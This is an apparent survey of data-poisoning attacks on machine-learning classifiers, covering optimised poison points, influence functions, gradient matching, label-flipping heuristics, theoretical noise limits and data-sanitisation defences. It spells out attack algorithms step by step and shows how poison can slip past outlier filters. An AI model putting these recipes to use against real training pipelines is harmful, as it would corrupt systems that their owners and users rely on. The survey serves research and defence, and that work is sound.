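An attacker can avoid storing H, because the formula needs only the vector H⁻¹v. The method of *conjugate gradients* finds this vector by repeatedly multiplying H by other vectors, and each product takes about as long as computing two ordinary gradients. But the formula holds only at weights that minimise the training objective, so the attacker has to retrain the model to a precise minimum every time the point moves.

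### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the SVM derivation to a broad family of models. They write the optimality conditions as f(D, w) = 0, where D is the training data, and obtain the response of the weights from

∂w/∂D = −(∂f/∂w)⁻¹ ∂f/∂D.

The name *machine teaching* comes from a related problem, in which a teacher picks examples to lead a student to a chosen conclusion. The method requires a convex training objective and conditions that vary smoothly with the data. It also requires changes to continuous values, so it can't be used to flip labels. The attacker doesn't need a new derivation for each model, but still has to retrain the model after every step.

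In one test, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit" and could alter any feature of its 4,601 training emails. Setting the word's frequency to zero in every email had an effort score of 390, on a scale that grows with the square of the changes. The computed attack achieved the same goal with a score of 232. Mei and Zhu call such attacks optimal in their paper's title but did not certify that they were globally optimal, as Costa and colleagues point out.

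The best attack also depends on how effort is measured. Mei and Zhu took 101 yearly counts of the days a Wisconsin lake was frozen and looked for the smallest changes that would hide the downward trend. The best attack spreads the changes over many years if effort is the sum of their squares, but alters only one year if effort is the sum of their absolute sizes.

When the attacker picks points from a fixed list, there is no gradient to follow, but the attacker can sometimes use greedy search instead. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) identified attacks with diminishing returns, where each added change helps less the more changes the attacker has already made. Greedy search has a guaranteed level of performance on such problems.

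Without this property, greedy search can choose badly. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies a regression line that predicts where a database stores each numbered key. It proves that the best single poisoning key always lies next to an existing one. In one example with two poisoning keys, greedy search picks 12 and then 10, but the best pair is 37 and 38.

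### Estimating one point's influence

An *influence function* estimates how a model would change if one training point counted slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from statistics to modern classifiers. If training minimises the average loss ℓ over n points, and a point z receives a small extra weight ε, the loss on a test point changes at the rate

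I(z, z_test) = −∇ℓ(z_test) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where the gradients are with respect to the model's weights. Adding a copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/n, and removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

The simplest case is a model that learns the average of some numbers by minimising ½(w − z)². With four numbers that average 2, the formula predicts that adding a 7 will raise the average by 5/4 = 1.25. The true increase is 5/5 = 1, because there are now five numbers. With 400 numbers that average 2, the estimate is 0.0125 and the true increase is 0.01247. But if 100 sevens are added to those 400 numbers, the estimate is again 1.25 and the true increase 1. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) corrects the formula for groups of points, which made the estimates more accurate for linear models.

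For a point that the attacker moves, the influence formula again gives −M H⁻¹v, and Koh and Liang note that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the earlier one on SVMs. They reduced the computation it requires. The attacker computes H⁻¹∇ℓ(z_test) once and reuses it to score every training point. The attacker can also estimate this vector from random samples of the training data. For a digit classifier trained on 55,000 images, ten runs of 5,000 sampled images each gave accurate results.

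The method fails on the raw hinge loss, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. H therefore contains no information about how close a support vector is to the kink, and the formula greatly overestimates influence. Koh and Liang fixed this by replacing the hinge with a smooth curve,

t · log(1 + exp((1 − y·g(x))/t)).

With t = 0.001, the predicted effects of removing points had a correlation of 0.95 with the effects measured by retraining.

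They then attacked a network that tells dogs from fish, freezing all its layers except the last. The network was trained on 1,800 images and correctly labelled 591 of 600 test images. For each of these 591, they tried to alter training images so that the retrained network would mislabel it. Altering one training image worked for 57 percent, two for 77 percent, and ten for all but one. The changes were so small that saving the images in the usual 8-bit format would erase them, so the experiment is better evidence that the model is sensitive to small changes in its training data than that the attack is practical.

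Freezing the other layers also left a convex problem, the kind on which influence functions work best. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined those experiments and the procedures for validating the estimates in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still lists influence-based poisoning of deep networks as an open challenge.

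### Running training backwards

Networks rarely reach an exact minimum, so Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiate the training steps themselves. Their method, *back-gradient optimisation*, computes the gradient for a planted point as follows:

1. Train the model for T steps of gradient descent with step size η, and keep only the final weights.
2. Set a vector dw to the gradient of the validation loss at those weights, and a vector dx to zero.
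3. Subtract η·M·dw from dx, then subtract η·H·dw from dw.
4. Undo one training step by moving the weights back up the training gradient.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all T steps are undone. The vector dx is then the gradient for moving the planted point.

Ordinary backpropagation would need to store the weights from every training step, which can take too much memory. Step 4 instead recovers them approximately, because it uses the gradient at the later weights rather than at the earlier ones. As with conjugate gradients, the attacker computes the products with M and H without building either matrix.

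In the one-weight example, five training steps with η = 0.25 give a gradient of 0.484v, close to the exact v/2, so a short training run can be enough. However, the method needs smooth weight updates and can miss effects that appear only later in training.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested it on spam and ransomware detectors, each trained on 100 samples. When the attacker controlled about 15 percent of the spam training data, the error rose to as much as 30 percent for two linear classifiers and 25 percent for a small neural network. On ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

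Poisoning less than 6 percent of the data almost doubled the error of a logistic regression classifier trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. In a targeted attack meant to make the classifier label 8s as 3s, poisoning less than 4 percent raised the error on 8s from about 20 to 50 percent.

With this method, ten planted images among 1,000 only slightly raised the error of the network with 450,000 weights, while the same attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2 to 4.3 percent. Images designed to poison logistic regression had no effect on the network. The trial was too small to show whether deep networks resist such poisoning or the search was too weak.

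Later work favours the second explanation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found an efficient way to compute gradients through the training of large models, and adjusted the training procedure so that these gradients were useful. They report that their poisoning attack outperformed earlier attacks on accuracy "by an order of magnitude". *Small edits, large models* (2026) describes a related 2025 method, MAGIC, which differentiates through all of training to estimate the effect of removing a document. It notes that influence functions require too much computation for large language models.

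*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) keeps the Hessian but approximates it with KFAC, which represents the curvature of each layer by two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices hold 2 million numbers, while the layer's full Hessian would hold a trillion. One of the paper's test problems is poisoning a digit classifier.

### Choosing the bad classifier first

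All the gradient methods above can get stuck in a poor local optimum. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, divide the problem in two. The attacker first chooses a classifier that makes the desired mistakes, then adds points until training produces something close to it:

1. Train a classifier on the clean data and the poisoning points chosen so far.
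2. Find the input and label for which the current classifier's loss exceeds the target's by the most.
3. Add that point to the training set and return to step 1.

Suppose the current spam filter gives a message a score of 3 and the target filter gives it −1. If the message is labelled "legitimate", its hinge loss is 4 under the current filter and 0 under the target, so adding it to the training data favours the target by 4. A message that scores 3 on both filters would not favour either, because it would add the same loss to both.

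The search can stop when the two losses differ by at most a chosen ε at every possible point. Suya and colleagues prove that for a convex loss with suitable regularisation, ε shrinks at least as fast as log T / T, up to a constant factor, where T is the number of poisoning points. Going from 100 points to 1,000 reduces this bound by a factor of almost seven.

The proof treats the attack as a game of online learning, in which a player repeatedly picks the classifier with the lowest total loss so far, as retraining does. The player's total excess loss over any fixed classifier, called regret, grows only logarithmically, so the average gap must shrink.

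The same paper gives a lower bound on the number of points any attack needs to produce a given classifier. In one test on census data with 15,682 training examples, the attacker wanted an SVM to label a group of low-income people as high-income. With 1,866 poisoning points, accuracy on that group fell from 100 to 0.5 percent. No attack could have produced the same classifier with fewer than about 1,667 points. The previous best method of this type, which uses copies of just two points, left accuracy at 15.4 percent.

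Lowering overall accuracy could take far more poison. For an SVM that separates 1s from 7s, reducing accuracy from 98.9 to 90.2 percent took 5,458 points added to 13,007 clean images. But on the dog and fish images, adding 32 points to 1,800 images reduced accuracy from 98.5 to 89.8 percent. The dog and fish data have more features than training images, which may explain why so few points were enough.

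The guarantee covers only how close the attack comes to its target, not whether that target is the most damaging one. Suya and colleagues chose targets by a rule of thumb. The attack also isn't especially fast, because it retrains the model for every point. Adding two copies of each point at a time halved the running time on the digits and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7 percent. For logistic regression, step 2 is a hard search problem that the attacker can solve only approximately.

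### Do linear classifiers need a bilevel search?

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue that poisoning a linear classifier doesn't require a full bilevel search. Their heuristic, BetaPoisoning, places each poisoning point where examples of the attacked class are densest and gives it the label of another class. It never trains the target classifier and needs only data similar to the training set.

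One way to search faster is to build each poisoning point as a weighted sum of randomly chosen examples and adjust only the weights. Fifteen examples were enough for images of digits, so the search had 15 variables instead of one for each of the 784 pixels.

Cinà and colleagues compared it with the gradient attacks on SVMs and logistic regression. In each case, the poison made up 20 percent of the final training set:

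| Target | Data | Points | Gradient attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | MNIST digit pairs | 100 | 123–168 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression | MNIST digit pairs | 100 | 261–460 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Linear SVM | CIFAR-10 class pairs | 75 | 40–116 seconds | 6–7 seconds |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 class pairs | 75 | 1.8–4.9 hours | 7–9 seconds |

The heuristic reduced accuracy about as much as the gradient attacks did, and sometimes more when the classifier was weakly regularised. In a two-dimensional illustration, though, it put the point far from where a single point would do the most damage. It probably compared well in large part because the gradient attacks can miss good combinations of points. The result is limited to linear classifiers and large amounts of poison.

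### Gradient matching for deep networks

Attacks on deep networks often aim to change the prediction for one chosen image. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a particular photo of an otter as a dog. Training on that photo with the label "dog" would work, but someone checking the data might notice. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) instead makes faint changes to correctly labelled dog images, so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would. The attacker takes one trained network, holds its weights fixed, and adjusts the dog images to maximise the cosine between their gradient and the mislabelled otter's. This *gradient matching* avoids both retraining and the Hessian of the full training objective.

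The attack succeeded in 90 percent of trials against newly trained networks when 1 percent of CIFAR-10's training images were altered by up to 16/255 per pixel value. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which differentiates through a few training steps, would take more than 500 days. The attack's theoretical justification assumes that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, but the attacker aligns them at only one set of weights.

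How well gradient matching works depends on the test. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that poisoning attacks were highly sensitive to the experimental setup, and built a common benchmark. On it, with changes of up to 8/255, gradient matching succeeded in 45 percent of trials when the victim used the same network design as the attacker, 36 percent when the design was similar, and 8 percent when it was less similar. Four earlier attacks never exceeded 4 percent. Computing the poison on six networks of all three designs raised gradient matching's average from 30 to 41 percent. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adapts the method to networks that use adversarial training, and *SAGE* (2026) still uses it to test a defence.

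Indiscriminate attacks can use an evasion search to produce the poison directly. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that avoid the bilevel problem by altering training images with PGD against an already trained network.

### Costs and guarantees

| Method | Models covered | Computation per point | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
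| Machine teaching | Convex models with smooth optimality conditions | Full training and a linear system at each step | Exact gradient, but possibly only a local optimum |
| Influence functions | Smooth convex models; unreliable for deep networks | Products with the Hessian; the 2017 attack also retrained the last layer at each step | Accurate for small changes to convex models |
| Back-gradient optimisation | Models trained by smooth updates, including neural networks | A short training run forwards and backwards at each step | None |
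| Model-targeted poisoning | Convex models | One training run and one search for the largest loss gap | Approaches any classifier that training can produce |
| BetaPoisoning | Linear classifiers | No training; about 0.1 seconds in the tests | None |
| Gradient matching | Neural networks | No retraining; optimises all the altered images together | Only if the gradients stay aligned throughout training |

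## Which training labels does an attacker flip?

An attacker must control the features of a training example to place a poisoning point, but control over labels alone is often easier to get. Many spam filters train on mail that users label themselves, and the PDF detector PDFrate prompts users to confirm its classifications, as *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* points out. Flipping a label also leaves no odd-looking input to notice.

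### Random errors and chosen ones

Labels can also be wrong by accident. In *random label noise*, every label has the same probability η of being wrong. As long as η is below 50 percent, most labels around any input are right, so the errors cancel out with enough data. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient learning algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy under such noise.

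An adversary can do more damage with the same number of errors. Theorists distinguish two cases:

- In *malicious noise*, each training example has a probability η of coming from the adversary, who chooses its features and label. Chance decides which examples these are.
- In *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the whole training set first, then picks about a share η of the examples and replaces them with anything.

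Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that under malicious noise at rate η, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, proved that the limit under nasty noise is 2η. At a noise rate of 10 percent, the limits are 11.1 and 20 percent. They apply to all but trivial learning problems, however much data and computing power the learner has.

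An example shows where the 2η limit comes from. Suppose one newsletter makes up 20 percent of all mail, and two possible rules for spotting spam differ only in how they label it. An adversary who controls 10 percent of the training data flips the labels on half the copies. The newsletter now appears equally often as spam and as legitimate mail, whichever rule is true. Whichever label the learner chooses is wrong under one of the rules, which gives an error of 20 percent, or 2η.

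Under malicious noise, the adversary cannot choose which examples to corrupt, so the newsletter must be rarer for the same attack to work. If the newsletter makes up 11.1 percent of mail, genuine copies make up 90 percent × 11.1 percent ≈ 10 percent of the training set. The adversary fills the 10 percent of the training set it controls with wrongly labelled copies, so each label again appears on half of the copies.

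Later papers describe these results loosely. For example, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* gives η/(1 − η) as the limit for "stochastic" label noise, but Kearns and Li proved it for malicious errors. The 2η limit applies to label flips because the adversary in the newsletter example changes only labels.

Both limits apply to classifiers that always give the same input the same answer. A classifier that labels each copy of the newsletter by coin toss is wrong only half the time. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomised classifiers can halve the limit for malicious noise and lower the limit for nasty noise to 1.5η, or to η if the adversary changes only labels. Blanc also showed that a classifier that isn't randomised can do about as well if no single input is very common, as the newsletter is.

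These are limits on what a learner can guarantee for every possible data set, so a particular data set may be harder to poison. The 2002 journal version of the nasty-noise paper shows that learners can come arbitrarily close to 2η, and Blanc notes that picking the classifier with the fewest training errors is enough to do this. An SVM can do worse than 2η because it minimises the hinge loss instead, so one mislabelled point far from the boundary can count as much as many ordinary errors.

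### Searching through 10²⁷ choices

An attacker who can flip 20 of 200 training labels has about 1.6 × 10²⁷ sets of labels to choose from. Training an SVM for each set, at a million SVMs per second, would take about 50 trillion years.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, who first published their study of label contamination in 2015, assume an attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm. If y holds the original labels and z the labels after the attack, the attacker must

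maximise over z: ½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢg_z(xᵢ))

subject to at most L flips,

where g_z is the SVM trained on z, and w is its weight vector. The attacker trains on the flipped labels but measures the damage with the original ones. This problem is NP-hard, so Xiao and colleagues propose four heuristics.

**alfa** looks for labels that fit some other classifier much better than they fit the clean one. Every point has a hinge loss under the clean SVM, written ξ⁰ with its original label and ξ¹ with the flipped one. It has two more under a candidate SVM, ε⁰ and ε¹. With qᵢ = 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, the attacker minimises

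½ w·w + C Σᵢ [(1 − qᵢ)(εᵢ⁰ − ξᵢ⁰) + qᵢ(εᵢ¹ − ξᵢ¹)].

To avoid an integer program, alfa lets q take fractional values and alternates two easier steps:

1. Hold the candidate SVM fixed and solve for q. This is a linear program, and it amounts to picking the L points whose flips lower the sum the most.
2. Hold q fixed and train the candidate SVM. This is a quadratic program like ordinary SVM training, except that a point can count partly with each label.

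Once the values converge, the attacker flips the L labels with the largest q. Suppose the clean SVM gives a positive point a score of 2, so its loss is 0 with the right label and 3 with the wrong one. If the candidate SVM gives the point a score of −1, its loss is 2 with the right label and 0 with the wrong one. Flipping the label then changes this point's term from 2 to −3. If the candidate SVM also gives the point a score of 2, the attacker gains nothing by flipping the label.

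The candidate's losses start at zero, so alfa first picks the points that the clean SVM classifies most confidently. It is fast but indirect because it never counts the retrained SVM's errors.

**alfa-cr** treats labels as continuous numbers, so a label can move gradually from +1 toward −1 and the attacker can follow the gradient of the damage. This gradient comes from the SVM's optimality conditions, as it does when the attacker moves a poisoning point. At regular intervals, the attacker turns the labels that have moved furthest into real flips, first one, then two, and so on up to L.

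The gradient's entry for a reserve point's label is 0, as it is for a planted point in reserve, even though completely flipping that label could turn the point into an error vector and move the boundary a long way.

**alfa-tilt** tries many sets of flips and keeps the one that rotates the boundary most. For each trial, it draws a random SVM and ranks the training points by

vᵢ = αᵢ/C − 0.1sᵢ − 0.1qᵢ,

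where sᵢ measures how confidently the clean SVM classifies the point correctly, and qᵢ measures the same for the random SVM. The attacker flips the L points with the lowest values and retrains. The first term is 1 for error vectors and 0 for reserve points, so the attack mostly flips reserve points. The last term coordinates the flips, so that they all push the boundary away from the random SVM's.

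The printed formula for choosing the best trial maximises the cosine of the angle between the old and new weight vectors. The cosine is largest when the boundary has not rotated, so an attacker who wants a large angle has to minimise the cosine instead.

**Correlated clusters** measures damage directly. It starts with a small population of flip sets, each with one random flip. For each set, it tries a random selection of further changes, trains an SVM for each change and counts the errors on the original labels. It then repeatedly applies the most harmful change found so far, adds the resulting set to the population and drops the least harmful set. A set that grows beyond L flips loses one. With 20 flips among 200 labels, each new set requires about 20 rounds of training. This makes it the slowest of the four methods, but it can find flips that do little damage alone and a lot together.

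### How much damage chosen flips do

Xiao and colleagues compared these searches with flipping the labels of the points nearest to the boundary, the points farthest from it, or random points. For random flips, they kept the best of ten draws.

The first experiments used artificial data with two features, 200 training points and 800 test points. Where a curved line separated the classes, the correlated clusters attack raised the test error of an RBF SVM from 2.5 to 21.75 percent by flipping 20 labels. Alfa-cr and alfa-tilt did more damage than alfa on data that a straight line could separate, but not on the curved data.

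The second test used 500 randomly selected training samples from each of five public data sets. When the attacker flipped 20 percent of the labels, the four searches raised the error to nearly 50 percent on most of the data sets, about the same as random guessing. The simple strategies barely reached 30 percent. Correlated clusters did best overall, raising the RBF SVM's error to almost 50 percent on two data sets, DNA sequences and seismic signals. On two others, alfa and alfa-tilt did similar damage with much less computation.

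Flipping the farthest points worked fairly well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF SVMs. The formula w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ helps explain the linear result. If C is so small that every point is an error vector, each α equals C. Swapping the labels of a positive point x⁺ and a negative point x⁻ then changes w by −2C(x⁺ − x⁻), so the change is largest for points that lie far apart. Cross-validation chose a C below 0.1 for the linear SVM on three of the five data sets. In an RBF SVM, a flipped point affects only its surroundings, so a flip far from the boundary may not move the boundary.

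The results show what a well-informed attacker can do to a small training set. Xiao and colleagues left the study of attackers with limited knowledge to future work, and they assumed that every label is equally hard to flip.

### Why bounded kernels did not help

Earlier theory suggested that the RBF SVM would be safer than the linear SVM. In 2004, Christmann and Steinwart showed that a bounded kernel can limit the influence of small changes to the training data. The RBF kernel is bounded, since it never exceeds 1, but the linear kernel is not.

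This bound protects against an attacker who moves points to extreme positions, which a label flipper cannot do. It also applies to each point separately, so the effects of several flips can add up. With C = 1 and γ = 0.5, a flipped error vector at a distance of 1 contributes up to 0.61 to the wrong side of the score, and five such points contribute about 3 before the rest of the SVM adjusts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear kernel may even make the SVM more vulnerable, because a few well-placed flips can bend a curved boundary, while a straight one would have to move as a whole.

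### An SVM that withstood 60 percent random flips

A more recent test seems to contradict these results. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, trained ten types of classifier to identify malware families and flipped between 10 and 100 percent of the labels. The SVM started at about 96 percent accuracy and hardly changed until more than 60 percent of the labels were wrong. Beyond 70 percent, its accuracy collapsed. (One sentence in the paper places the flips in the test set, but the rest describes flipped training labels. Wrong test labels would also have lowered the measured accuracy from the start.)

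The main difference is that Bhargava and Stamp flipped labels at random. They also used seven classes instead of two. With two classes, flipping 60 percent of the labels makes the wrong label more common than the right one, so a good learner would learn the classes in reverse. With seven classes, if each of the six wrong labels is equally likely, flipping 60 percent leaves 40 percent of a family's samples with the right label and 10 percent with each wrong one. The right label remains the most common until the flip rate reaches 6/7, or about 86 percent.

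Bhargava and Stamp do not state how they chose the replacement labels, so this calculation may not match their experiment exactly. One family made up 54 percent of the 8,054 samples, and the four smallest together made up 3 percent, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on the small ones.

The random forest averaged out the errors less well than the SVM. It was more accurate on clean data, at about 98 percent, but its accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of flipped labels rose to 60 percent. A small neural network was slightly more robust than the SVM.

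Bhargava and Stamp left flips chosen by the attacker to future work. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compares them with random flips at the same budget. The attacker controls part of the data for a model that several computers train together, sees the current weights and picks new flips in every round. For each example, the attacker calculates how much flipping its label would turn the training gradient away from the direction it would take without the attack, then makes the most harmful flips. For logistic regression, this greedy rule is provably the best choice for a single round, but not necessarily for the whole training run.

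On images of digits and on CIFAR-10, the chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than random ones. Access to more of the data often helped the attacker more than being allowed to flip a larger share of a small part. For example, an attacker who flips 5 percent of all labels can pick the most harmful ones if they control half the data, but must flip every label they control if they control only 5 percent.

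### Flipping a single prediction

An attacker who targets a single class may need to flip very few labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 training labels, or 0.5 percent, made a vehicle classifier label 95.7 percent of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen nothing wrong. Trucks made up only about 3 percent of the data, and misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points.

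*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who wants to change the prediction for one input, such as their own loan application. The attacker knows that the victim uses a linear classifier but not how the victim trains it. Gupta and colleagues look for the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the attacker's input the desired label.

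They prove that deciding whether a given number of flips is enough is NP-complete. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link:

- Each node becomes a training point labelled −1, with a 1 in a feature of its own.
- Each link becomes a training point labelled +1, with a 1 in the features of its two nodes and in one extra feature.
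- The target has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1.

In a classifier without a threshold b, the extra feature must then have a negative weight. Each link point can be positive only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, and the attacker must flip the label of that node's own point. Every link therefore needs at least one flipped node. Flipping a link point's label instead never reduces the number of flips. For a triangle of three nodes, the attacker needs two flips.

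(The printed proof overlooks b. With b = −10, a weight of 5 on every node and 9 on the extra feature, the classifier fits every label and the target without any flips. Adding enough points labelled +1 whose features are all zero forces b to be at least 0, which repairs the proof.)

Small cases can still go to a solver. An integer program with one yes/no variable per training point finds the classifier that labels the target as desired and disagrees with the fewest training labels. For larger data sets, Gupta and colleagues calculate two bounds:

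- **Lower bound.** They split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. If three parts need at least 0, 2 and 1 flips, the whole set needs at least 3, because any classifier for the whole set must also deal with each part.
- **Upper bound.** They add many copies of the target with the desired label and train an ordinary linear classifier. If it labels the target as desired, flipping every training label it disagrees with is enough.

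Flipping the labels of two other 0s among 1,404 training images was enough for a linear classifier to classify one handwritten 0 as a 4. Gupta and colleagues calculated both bounds for every test point in 15 data sets, usually within a few minutes per point. The table shows six of the data sets. "Success" is how often the target received the desired label after the researchers flipped the labels identified by the upper bound and retrained the classifier.

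| Data | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38 (2.9%) | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 (13%) | 98% |
| Tweets, by word counts | 18,000 | 8 | 4,256 (24%) | 100% |
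| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 (32%) | 93% |

The bounds are far apart, so the true minimum is unknown for most inputs. The lower bound is often close to zero because a linear classifier with more features than training points can usually fit any labels. Splitting 10,800 images into 20 or more parts leaves at most 540 images in each, fewer than the 784 features. The bound is more useful for some inputs. In the census data, it was zero for most test points but above 500 for 5 percent of them. For some neural networks and voting ensembles, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces such bounds with exact certificates.

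The upper bounds are also easy to misread. On the digits, 11 flips are enough for a suitable classifier to exist, but the victim's training produced one only 17 percent of the time. On noisy data, the count includes every training point that a linear classifier would get wrong anyway, so it can greatly overstate how many flips an attacker needs.

A comparison on the tweets illustrates the second problem. An earlier method, IP-relabel, requires the attacker to know the victim's model and estimates which flips will change a prediction from their influence on that model. Where it found a solution, it needed 216 flips on average instead of 4,256, but after retraining, its flips changed the prediction only 54 percent of the time. It found solutions for every test point in only two of the 15 data sets, and for only 8 percent of the digits. The flips from Gupta's method succeeded more often on all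 but two data sets, both made up of student essays.

### Flips chosen on a stand-in model

An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's model can use a surrogate model to choose which labels to flip. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) tested how well such flips transfer. The attacker first picks a target weight vector w*, then looks for flips that turn the surrogate's weight vector w toward w*. To lower accuracy in general, the attacker gets w* by training on the data with every label reversed.

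As in alfa-cr, the search allows fractional flips and follows a gradient. Zhao and colleagues simplify the calculation by treating each α as fixed, so changing label i changes w at a rate of αᵢxᵢ. The attacker then only has to retrain the classifier once per step, without solving a system of equations. Because the search can end in a local optimum, they start it from 50 random points and keep the best result.

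On the W8a data set, flipping 30 percent of the labels reduced a linear SVM's accuracy from 90 to 30 percent. The attack did significantly more damage than alfa or the best of 50 random draws, and it scaled better to large data sets.

To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels using five surrogates and measured the accuracy of eight types of victim. These results compare linear and RBF surrogates:

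| Data | Surrogate | Linear SVM's accuracy | RBF SVM's accuracy | Naive Bayes accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | Linear SVM | 40% | 49% | 39% |
| Australian | RBF SVM | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| Spambase | Linear SVM | 45% | 55% | 35% |
| Spambase | RBF SVM | 83% | 54% | 78% |
| Skin | Linear SVM | 56% | 58% | 56% |
| Skin | RBF SVM | 94% | 38% | 58% |

Flips chosen on a linear SVM also worked against nonlinear classifiers, but flips chosen on an RBF SVM did much less damage to linear ones. This is probably because an RBF SVM has local weaknesses that a linear classifier lacks. A linear surrogate is therefore the better choice for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model.

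Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were about 70 percent accurate in most of these tests, almost regardless of the surrogate. This may have little to do with transfer, because Zhao and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy on the training points. If 30 percent of the training labels are flipped, a classifier that memorises them matches exactly 70 percent of the original labels.

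The attacker in these tests still needs the victim's training data, and flipping 30 percent of the labels requires a lot of access. In a two-dimensional illustration, the flipped labels fell into two clusters, mostly at the edges of the data, and were similar for all five surrogates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a defender who finds one flipped label should check the points around it. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes another defense, which is to train an SVM against simulated flips.

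## Do data filtering and robust training stop poisoning?

A defender can try to remove poison before training (*data sanitisation*) or train the classifier to depend less on any small group of examples. With either approach, it matters what the defence assumes about the attacker, how much accuracy it loses when nobody attacks, and whether anyone has tested it against an attacker who knew about it.

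### What filters look for

Most filters score how unusual each training point is and discard the highest scorers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of them:

- The *distance filter* measures how far a point lies from the centre of its class, which is the average of all points with that label.
- The *slab filter* measures this distance only along the line that joins the two class centres.
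- The *nearest-neighbour filter* measures the distance to the point's fifth-nearest neighbour.
- The *loss filter* trains a classifier on all the data and discards the points that fit it worst.
- The *SVD filter* finds a small set of directions that captures most of the data and measures how far a point lies outside them.

Suppose legitimate emails cluster within 3 units of (0, 0) and spam within 3 units of (10, 0). An attacker plants a point at (0, 8) with the label "legitimate". The distance filter removes it. The slab filter keeps it, because that filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, and the point is level with its own class centre in that direction. The nearest-neighbour filter removes a single point at (0, 8), but it keeps all six if the attacker plants six copies there, because each copy has five neighbours at distance zero.

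Filters work well against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual gradient attacks only keep each feature within its permitted range, so the poisoning points often end up far from any genuine data. An outlier filter greatly reduced the damage these attacks did to linear classifiers, but it did not stop label flips.

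### A bound on what can pass

Trying attacks one by one can't show that a filter is safe. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead bound the damage from every attack whose points pass a given filter. For any weights w, let

U(w) = (average loss of w on the clean data) + ε · (highest loss of w at any point that passes the filter),

where ε is the number of poisoning points divided by the number of clean points. Whatever points the attacker adds, the trained classifier's average loss on the clean data is at most U(w). Training minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned data, so the trained classifier's total is no higher than that of w, which is at most U(w). The clean part can't exceed the total, because no loss is negative.

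For example, suppose some w has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 at any point that passes the filter. With 3 percent poison, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the classifier mislabels at most 11 percent of the clean data.

Steinhardt's team finds the lowest bound by repeatedly picking the permitted point with the highest loss and adjusting w to reduce U(w). The points picked along the way also form an attack, and if it causes a loss close to the bound, the bound is tight.

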